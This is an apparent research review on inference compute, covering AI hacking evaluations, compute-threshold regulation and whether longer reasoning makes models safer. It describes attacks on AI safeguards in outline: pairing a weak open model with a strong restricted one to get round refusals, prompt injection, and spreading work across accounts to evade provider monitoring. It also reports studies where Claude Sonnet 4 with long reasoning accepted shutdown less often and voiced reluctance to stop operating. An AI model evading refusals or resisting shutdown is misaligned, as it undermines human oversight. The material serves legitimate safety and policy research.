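In mid-2026, AISI compared open models with the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it tested, roughly matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one released seven months earlier on cyber ranges. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On the short tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and using a larger set of tasks didn't change which closed models the open ones matched.

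Open models were also cheaper. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the two Claude Opus models. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved. AISI ran the open models through other providers and based its cost figures for them on advertised prices, so actual costs may vary.

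For the cost of one Opus run on The Last Ones, an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times. But V4-Pro made less progress on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-5.2 got stuck around step 11. Repeated runs help only if a model occasionally gets past the step where it usually gets stuck, in which case some runs may go much further. The averages don't show whether this happens.

Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a clearer example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested it together shortly before its planned open release. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and completed it in one run out of ten. The strongest closed models averaged 28.5 steps and completed the range in six or seven runs out of ten.

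If Kimi K3 succeeds 10% of the time and the runs are independent, an attacker needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. With a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the attacker needs only two, so Kimi would be cheaper only if each run cost less than one eleventh as much. But an attacker who can't get the restricted model doesn't have that choice. At GLM-5.2's price of $46 per run, 22 runs would cost about $1,000, though Kimi's price may differ. The 10% estimate is also uncertain because it comes from one success in ten runs, and the true rate could be under 1% or above 40%.

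On a separate benchmark of 41 flaws in web-browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which gives an attacker control of the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. The test doesn't show whether retries would close that gap. A model with a 2% chance of success on every flaw would fail all 41 about 44% of the time with one attempt at each, but it would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts at any one flaw.

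So an open model can replace a restricted one for an attack that it sometimes completes, provided the attacker can afford the failed attempts and start again after each one. For attacks it never completes, the attacker has to wait for a better open model. According to Help Net Security, the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open models will probably reach Astra's level in computer security during 2027.

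### Combining models that are safe on their own

An attacker may be able to combine a weak open model with a strong restricted one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that two models together could complete harmful tasks that neither could complete alone. Many such tasks have a difficult part that is harmless in itself and an easy part that is openly harmful. The stronger model could do the difficult part, and the weaker one did not refuse to do the harmful part.

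In one experiment, researchers asked for programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused, and Llama 2 70B rarely wrote a working program. Over 300 examples, each model alone succeeded about 3% of the time or less, while the two together succeeded 43% of the time. Dividing the work into the same kind of steps but giving them all to one model helped very little. The gain therefore came from the difference between the models, and more calls to either one would not have produced it.

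The gain depended on which models were paired. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, improved only from 25% to 31% with Claude 3 Opus. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than security experts to judge the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

There is much less evidence from 2026 on combining models. While repeating its hacking challenges, RAND saw one model build on progress that another had made on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND observed this incidentally and didn't measure how often it happens. Open models have improved a great deal since 2024, so an attacker probably needs less help from a restricted model than before, though one may still be worth using for the hardest step of a task.

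Tests that examine one model at a time can miss the risks of combining models. Combining models also makes refusals less effective, because a model given only the harmless part of a task has nothing harmful to refuse.

### What providers and defenders can do

Running a closed model for 15 hours and 73 million tokens leaves a record with its provider. Even if each request looks harmless, the provider can look for a pattern across all of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company refuses a wider range of risky security requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and uses more context when monitoring them. Repeated attempts can also overcome a model's refusals, but they give the provider more evidence of misuse to detect.

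An attacker can make a large job less visible by spreading it over many accounts or providers. The developer has no record of the job if the attacker privately runs an open model or a stolen copy of a closed one.

Defenders can buy the same compute. AISI's engineers, security staff and cyber researchers spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of their own research platform for weaknesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model, using under £150 of tokens, found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. Exploiting the weakness required five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens.

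Most of the effort was human labor. When the models only read the source code, they reported many problems as serious, but experienced engineers found that a lot of these were minor or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to start but ended up taking the most human time. An attacker who can test reports automatically needs only one that works, whereas a defender has to sort through all of them and fix the real problems without breaking anything else.

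Defenders have some advantages too. They can read their own code, test their systems without hiding, and sometimes use restricted models months before similar open ones appear. Early access helps only if they use it to find and fix flaws.

Defenders can also make repeated attempts harder. In the ranges, a failed run has no consequences and the next one starts fresh. On a real network, a failed attack can alert the owner, who may then block the next one, so the attempts are no longer independent. The cost per success measured in a range therefore probably underestimates the cost of attacking one well-monitored company. It may be more accurate for an attacker who tries many poorly defended companies and needs only some of the attacks to work.

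This protection depends on how good the monitoring is. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials.

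## What happens to rules and security measures built around training compute?

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to define which models they cover. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and few companies can afford large amounts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. California's SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP together with a revenue test. An executive order by President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

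According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), such rules assume that AI becomes more capable mainly through larger-scale pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. If the assumption holds, a government can find the most capable models by looking for the largest training runs, and can hold rivals back by denying them chips. This approach doesn't account for the compute a model uses after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU threshold, the revoked US threshold and the UK's looser benchmarks, and found that none of them covers inference.

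Ord (2025) made an early challenge to rules based on training compute in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revision of an essay the philosopher wrote for Forethought earlier that year. He cited reports that training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because developers were running out of good text. Developers were turning to inference instead. Ord argued that the consequences depend on whether the extra inference happens at deployment, when customers use the model, or during the training of the next model.

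### Extra inference at deployment

If pretraining stalls and models improve only by using more inference compute per task, fewer copies can run at once. The chips used to train a model can later run it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that got its ability from pretraining.

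In January 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, applied the same point to a scenario by the writer Holden Karnofsky. In that scenario, whoever builds the first human-level AI uses the chips that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year, and the copies overpower humanity through speed and coordination. Kidd found this much less plausible if each task costs thousands of dollars, as it did at o3's highest setting. He became slightly more worried about a single system that reasons better than people.

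The 1% figure is too low, because the equally capable model would be larger and each of its tokens would take more compute. By the rule of thumb in the Forethought essay, each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, so 100 times the inference matches about 25 times the pretraining. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with 25 times the pretraining compute has five times as many parameters. The model that relies on inference could therefore handle about 5% as many tasks as the larger one, which is still a large reduction.

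Early human-level systems would also be expensive. Each tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of a task up to tenfold, so the first AI able to do a certain job might cost more than paying a person to do it. Safety researchers could then study such systems, and politicians could see them at work, before they changed the economy. If the systems were cheap from the start, their owners could immediately spend the profits on more chips and more copies.

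Stolen weights (the model's parameters) would be worth less, because a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which is most of the total cost of a widely used service. Under Ord's formula for lifetime compute, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens that gives 1,000-token answers uses more compute for inference than for pretraining after 10 billion answers, or 30 billion if each training token takes three times as much compute as a generated one. Ord makes an exception for a thief who needs far fewer answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons, and could afford a huge inference budget for a handful of questions. Open-weight models would likewise become less attractive to ordinary users, who have to pay for the inference, but more of these models could help with a small number of dangerous tasks.

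Finally, training-compute thresholds would miss some capable models. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. His rule of thumb gives a slightly lower figure, about 10²⁶·⁸, which is still well above both legal thresholds. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, gives DeepSeek-R1 as a real example. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its reported performance matched that of OpenAI's o1. A model below both thresholds could therefore reach the frontier of its time, though it is unclear how much of R1's performance came from long reasoning, because DeepSeek may also have trained more efficiently.

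Governments would also find this kind of scaling harder to track. Training works best in one large data centre, whereas a company can spread inference over many sites. Ord expects that export controls on chips, identity checks on cloud customers and monitoring of the largest data centres would become less effective.

### How these predictions have held up

By late 2026 pretraining progress had sped up, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that the company had published for models going back to GPT-3.5. The figures measure how badly each model, before any later training, predicts OpenAI's own code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The change means that developers have been improving pretraining and using more inference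 at the same time. It isn't evidence that training compute grew sevenfold, because better algorithms or data could explain part of it.

Falling costs also weaken the limit on copies. If inference for a given capability gets ten times cheaper each year, as Kidd estimated, a hundredfold increase in cost per task would be offset in two years. The number of copies also depends on the supply of chips, so it may grow more slowly than prices fall. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would take about three years to make up for a hundredfold increase in compute per task. The number of copies would grow more slowly if developers used some of the savings for longer tasks.

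Current deployments are large, though far from Karnofsky's hundreds of millions. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research platform at any one time in August 2026. That figure excludes Anthropic's customers and its other systems, so it is a poor guide to how many copies the company's chips could support.

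The prediction that early systems will be expensive has a mixed record. OpenAI's o3 fitted the prediction well at its highest setting. The first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, did not, because its estimated cost per success was well below a human expert's pay. Whether a new ability starts out more expensive than human labour seems to depend on the task.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that weights are still well worth stealing. The company told investors in October 2026 that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights. In November it announced a delay of at least six weeks for security and alignment work. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* treats these as the same delay and points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates. Even so, Anthropic would have had less reason to tell investors that preventing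 theft was worth a delay if it thought high inference costs protected its weights.

Open models also remain important. In the AISI tests described earlier, a hacking run of 100 million tokens cost about half as much with the open model GLM-5.2 as with Claude Opus. Ord assumed that inference would be the larger part of the cost. That may well be true, but these prices don't exclude many people.

### How costly answers become training data

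The developer can also use the extra inference internally, by training a new model on the old model's best answers, as in Gwern's objection in the first section. Ord calls the compute-heavy search for answers "amplification" and the training "distillation". Repeating the two steps is called iterated distillation and amplification.

DeepMind used this process in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Training started with a randomly initialised network that suggested moves and estimated who would win from a given position. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, so network and search together played better than the network alone. Two such players played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won each game. The improved network guided the next round of search,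 and the cycle repeated.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. Training levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games. The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best humans score in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the network still had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. So training had moved a lot of skill into the weights, but search during play still added more than 2,000 points.

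Go has a perfect verifier because the rules determine who won. For tasks without one, such as writing essays, Ord suggests that a developer could generate many drafts, revise them and keep the ones that other models rate highest. This brings back the problem of unreliable scorers. He also warns that the process may level off early, need ever larger models or take too long per round. As of October 2025, he had not seen a company succeed with it for language models.

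Reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning is closely related, because it also uses many attempts to improve the weights. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports figures from Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan that suggest how much it can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining error (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining error, at 0.876, but scored only 137. Because o1 and o3 also write much more before they answer, the figures don't show how much of their gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from extra inference during the test.

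A training-compute threshold can cover inference used during training. The model from the first section has 100 billion active parameters and took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Having it make 64 attempts at each of 100 million problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord says inference during training counts as training compute under the EU Act, so the total of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put the model above the Act's threshold.

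However, the rule may apply too late. According to Ord, the Act requires oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market, so a developer could complete several rounds of improvement without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites legal work by Pistillo, which concludes that the Act also applies to models used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that it remains unclear what the Act's duties for such models would mean for inference. Ord thinks companies should have to disclose the current capabilities of their systems and their near-term plans to improve them.

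Distillation between models leaves another gap, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, and the small model's own training compute may stay far below the threshold. Caparelli Piochi notes that limits on inference wouldn't cover this either, since the small model doesn't need long reasoning to use what it has learned. He suggests that developers disclose where their training data came from.

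### What a training threshold can still catch

The main reply to Ord is that training compute limits how much inference can add. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so they are likely to remain the most capable, and gains from inference tend to level off. Ord accepts part of this reply. In his February essay he wrote of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but in the October version he wrote only that inference would "complicate" it. Epoch AI similarly concludes that training compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to capability, but that policies based on it keep advantages that many alternatives lack.

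A regulator could allow for inference by lowering the training compute threshold. If extra inference can replace at most s orders of magnitude of training compute, the threshold must be 10^(26−s) FLOP to catch every model that can match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that s is about 1 for most language tasks, which gives a threshold of 10²⁵. For tasks where attempts and checks take little compute, they estimate 3 to 4, which gives 10²² to 10²³. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP, and the model can run on a good laptop, so a threshold that low would cover a great many harmless models. The reply to Ord is therefore fairly strong for most tasks but weak for those that a computer can check, which include much of hacking.

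The calculation also assumes that 10²⁶ FLOP of training will keep producing the same level of capability, which Anthropic's recent disclosure shows is false. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which the company published on 4 December 2026, states that most of its models that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that many used "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

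Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. So a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already misses some highly capable models at ordinary inference budgets. Better algorithms have weakened the link between training compute and capability, and extra inference compute weakens it further.

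Anthropic did not give a figure for each model. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the large Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that several of the Opus models used less. If he is right, the 10²⁶ threshold still covers the company's largest models. "Considerably less" than 10²⁶ could be above or below 10²⁵, so outsiders can't tell how many Claude models fall below the EU threshold.

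McCandlish says that Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026, having called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than it affects most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A lower threshold would still need further cuts as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 were equivalent to tripling training compute. If methods improved that much every year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress.

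This matters even more for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, which would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov now guesses that some Opus models took about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so such a cluster would be about 0.125% of the total. Nesov replies that the most dangerous capabilities may still need much more compute, in which case monitoring would keep some of its value.

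### Rules for inference itself

The simplest repair would be to count inference compute toward the threshold. Ord sees a basic difficulty with this, because current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a combined one would depend on how each customer uses the object. He also considers a two-level rule that would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus those above 10²⁴ FLOP trained to use long reasoning. This makes the rule more complicated and the line less clear. Since leading developers now routinely train their models to reason at length, the second level would come close to a plain threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

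Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call to the model. Regulators could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and the provider's logs. The declaration would cost little, and evaluators could use it to decide how large a budget to test. But a limit per call doesn't cap the total reasoning used for a task. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attack on AISI's hardest network used 73 million tokens, which would fit into about 730 calls of 100,000 tokens each. A declared budget per task would be more informative, but the provider often can't tell which calls belong to the same task, especially if a customer uses several accounts. For open-weight models, the developer can only publish a recommendation, which users can ignore.

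Another proposal is to test for dangerous capabilities at several budgets, up to the highest that customers can use. Ord would let regulators classify models by the results of such tests instead of relying on compute alone. SB 53 as passed doesn't allow this, he says, but the EU Act does, because the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities. The EU threshold leaves out inference compute, but the code of practice that spells out the Act's duties already requires developers of models above the threshold to take it into account.

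Such tests measure what regulators care about, but they have practical limits, including the cost and the difficulty of choosing a budget described in the previous sections. An open model has no maximum budget, and even with a closed one a customer can run many attempts in parallel. Ansari also points out that developers report on their own tests, and outsiders have no independent proof that the tests took place as described. A developer can run the tests only once it has a model, and by then someone could already steal the weights. A training-compute threshold gives regulators earlier warning, which is a good reason to keep one for deciding which models to test.

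Governments could also monitor large inference workloads. Cloud companies and AI providers would identify their customers, record how much compute they use and report unusual jobs, much as banks report suspicious payments. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference and finds that 15 rely on technology that a major provider already sells. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

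That readiness depends on the provider being honest and the user lacking great resources. Ansari rates none of the mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A regulator would also need proof that a provider's records are true. Ansari estimates that secure hardware that certifies which model produced an answer is two or three years from use in this role, and that mathematical proofs of the same thing are perhaps five to ten years away. Monitoring requests closely also intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training runs, because requests reveal what people ask.

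The size of a job is also a poor sign of danger. The 73-million-token attack cost $168, less than many companies spend on ordinary programming work, so a reporting threshold low enough to catch it would flood the authorities with reports of harmless jobs. A much higher threshold might detect someone running thousands of agents, but the authorities would have to cover far more than the leading AI companies, because most of the world's AI compute lies outside them, according to Epoch AI. They would also miss anyone who runs an open model on private hardware.

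Some lawmakers want to regulate companies instead of measuring each model. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act proposed in the US Congress would require a licence only from firms with very large revenues and AI spending. A company above those limits would stay covered whether it put its compute into training, inference or better algorithms. Ord also mentions regulating companies as a possible answer to secret progress inside AI developers. But a small firm that downloads a capable open model and buys a lot of inference for one dangerous task would fall below the Act's limits.

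## Does longer reasoning make a model behave more safely?

Extra inference compute can help a model complete a dangerous task, but it could also make the model more likely to refuse. A model that reasons before it answers can compare a request with its rules, or notice that a web page contains instructions from someone other than the user. It can also get distracted, or end up with a worse answer than its first one. Most experiments on this question test the same model at several reasoning lengths.

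### Reasoning as a defence

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In each test, an attacker controlled part of what the model read and tried to make it give a wrong or forbidden answer. The researchers varied the attacker's effort and the amount of reasoning they requested from the model. They did not train the models against these attacks. Adversarial training, the usual defence, does this but only covers attacks the developer can anticipate.

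In the simplest tests, the model was given an arithmetic problem and a block of text it had been told to ignore. An attacker wrote that text to change the model's answer, for example to make it 42 whatever the problem was. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In another test, the model looked up an answer on a web page containing planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. With enough reasoning, the attack stopped working in most settings.

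A little reasoning sometimes left the model more vulnerable to attack than almost none. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the model needed some reasoning to comply, and it reliably ignored the instruction only with more reasoning.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They succeeded at all five reasoning levels, but needed about twice as many attempts per success at the highest level (22.6) as at the lowest (11.0). The middle three levels each took about 16. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time against the lowest level and 19% against the highest.

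Two studies from 2026 also found benefits. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested a model on harmful requests that it had to piece together from scattered information. With no other text around the pieces, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. *Think Before You Lie* found that models from several families chose the honest option more often when they had to reason first. The models often weighed both options evenly instead of arguing for honesty, so it is unclear why reasoning helped.

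### Unclear rules and early decisions

More reasoning helped much less when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. In one OpenAI test, an automated attacker reworded harmful requests until the model gave a relevant answer. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Many of the reworded requests no longer clearly broke the rules, so Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies.

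The study compares the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix a vague one. The model also has to know the rules and distinguish instructions from data, and the study doesn't show that longer reasoning helps with either.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They used the s1 method described earlier to set the length of reasoning between 100 and 16,000 tokens. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Its success at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompts explicitly told the models how to behave. Reasoning length made little difference on openly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every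 length.

One possible explanation is that whether a model refuses or complies is often determined before it writes any reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open models 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model would refuse, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. When they kept the first fifth of the reasoning and generated several answers from it, the answers nearly always agreed.

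Early decisions can be correct, since many prompts are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. But compared with no reasoning, reasoning changed a model's usual response to at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. Three models became more willing to answer both, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. With only harmful prompts in the test, GPT-OSS-20B would have seemed to become safer, and its additional refusals of harmless requests would not have been measured.

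The content of a model's reasoning may matter more for safety than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused an attack than when they gave in, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, but it could explain why thousands of extra tokens about how to complete a task do little for safety.

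### When the reasoning causes the harm

The OpenAI study judged a model by its final answer. Wu and colleagues point out that this assumes an attacker can't read the reasoning. If the attacker can, a model that writes out a secret while deciding to withhold it has already leaked it. The risk grows with each token, just as coverage grows with each attempt. If every token has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing something unsafe, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one unsafe token is at least about 1% for 100 tokens of reasoning and about 80% for 16,000.

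Wu and colleagues checked models' reasoning for signs that they had followed planted instructions. The reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B, a small model from DeepSeek, showed no such signs about 90% of the time when it was 100 tokens long, but less than 20% of the time at 16,000 tokens. That drop overstates the danger of prompt injection, because the attacker usually needs to change the final output. An attacker seeking secrets or dangerous information, though, may only need to see the reasoning.

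Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't make it safer if it can use tools before it finishes reasoning. In one test, Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model made no unsafe tool calls with 100 tokens of reasoning, but its safety score fell to about 87% with 8,000 tokens. The models only wrote out simulated calls, so the test is weak evidence about real agents.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, ran agents in a test environment where their tool calls took effect. Reasoning made planted instructions succeed less often against Qwen3 but more often against Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the benefit OpenAI found for its own models doesn't extend to every model.

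### Distraction and self-preservation

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning lowers the score. In one, the model has to say how many fruits someone has, given an apple and an orange and some irrelevant probability statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from about 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

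In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it examples of real students and their grades largely fixed this. Standard arithmetic tests showed no such decline, so an evaluator who used only those would have missed the problem.

The study also included 15 sets of questions about behaviour relevant to advanced AI, such as whether a model accepts being switched off. On the shutdown questions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the accepting answer 60% of the time without extended reasoning and 47% with the most reasoning. OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at about 71%. When Sonnet 4 reasoned at length, it often described a reluctance to stop operating, while questioning whether that preference was real.

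These results are modest evidence of danger. The models answered multiple-choice questions about being switched off, and none tried to prevent it. The researchers focused on these questions because they showed clear trends, while results on most other question sets were flat or noisy. With so many combinations of models and questions, a few trends could arise by chance.

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that its measure of alignment failure rose with longer reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with 4,096 tokens of reasoning. For the larger Qwen3-14B, it rose from 3.1% to 5.4%.

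### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a different problem from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

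The researchers sampled at least 30 answers per question in most tests, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tests covered science questions, software repairs and safety questions. Incoherence was higher where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so they compared answers to the same question. On the science questions, the longer half of the answers was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were more incoherent.

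Incoherence can rise even when total error falls. If bias² falls from 30 to 5 while variance stays at 10, total error falls from 40 to 15, but incoherence rises from 25% to 67%. A safety evaluator therefore needs to know total error as well as incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In one example consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. But the tests had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives suited them reasonably well. They warn that bias, meaning consistent error, could dominate if developers train a capable model on a badly specified objective. The tests also could not reveal a hidden goal that a model pursues only in certain situations.

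Jia and colleagues found a similar increase in randomness in agents exposed to planted instructions. When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 91% of the variance in its outcomes was already fixed when it read the instruction. Reasoning lowered that figure to 62%, so more depended on what the agent happened to write next. Two runs of the same task had different outcomes up to 35% of the time for agents that reason, so a single run per task is a poor test of their safety.

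Parallel scaling can reduce this randomness. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is much harder for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

### Longer reasoning or repeated answers?

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 61 published medical cases. The researchers gave 21 configurations of eight models a doctor's notes that left out the correct diagnosis and recommended unsuitable next steps, some of them dangerous. They ran each configuration 20 times on each case and measured how often it repeated the harmful recommendations.

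Increasing the reasoning budget did not consistently reduce this across model families. GPT-5 did improve, and the misleading notes lowered its diagnostic accuracy by 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points with reasoning, compared with 10.4 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such trend.

The researchers also tried a filter that kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the 20 answers.

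| Possible harm | Harmful steps repeated in at least one answer | Harmful steps left after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

This comparison overstates the filter's benefit to a hospital that had been running the model once per case, because the middle column counts a step even if it appeared in only one of the 20 answers. The figures imply that a single answer would repeat, on average, between about 4% and 19% of the potentially fatal steps, so the filter's 5.3% could be a large improvement or none at all.

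The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful recommendations and required 20 answers instead of one. The study did not hold compute equal between the filter and longer reasoning, so it doesn't show which works better for the same amount of compute. The 20 answers were generated separately, but from the same model and the same misleading notes. A majority filter keeps a bad recommendation if the model repeats it in most of its answers. After filtering, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps.

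Longer reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct. When it started with the correct diagnosis and a doctor argued for a plausible wrong one, it kept the correct one 54.3% of the time without reasoning and 93.8% with more reasoning. But when it started with a wrong diagnosis and the doctor argued for the correct one, the share of cases in which it switched fell from 86.4% to 26.3%. Any system that relies on people to catch a model's mistakes needs to be tested for both effects.

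### Requested length and natural length

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they produced longer reasoning. When OpenAI requested more reasoning, attacks generally became less successful. But at every setting except the lowest, the 5% of attempts with the longest reasoning were more vulnerable on average than attempts of median length. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern for incoherence. Larger requested budgets reduced it slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but answers that were longer at the same budget were much more incoherent.

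Long reasoning can be a symptom of failure as well as a cause, because a model may write more when its reasoning is already confused. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but one attempt may still be longer than the others because it started badly. Changing the requested reasoning budget is therefore a better test of whether a user should choose a higher setting.

Requested token budgets don't control reasoning length exactly either. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of tokens requested and the number a model used. For this reason, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of bias in model answers, measures the tokens each model used instead of relying on the setting. Inserting "Wait", as s1 does, gives more control over length but may produce reasoning unlike what the model would write at a higher effort setting.

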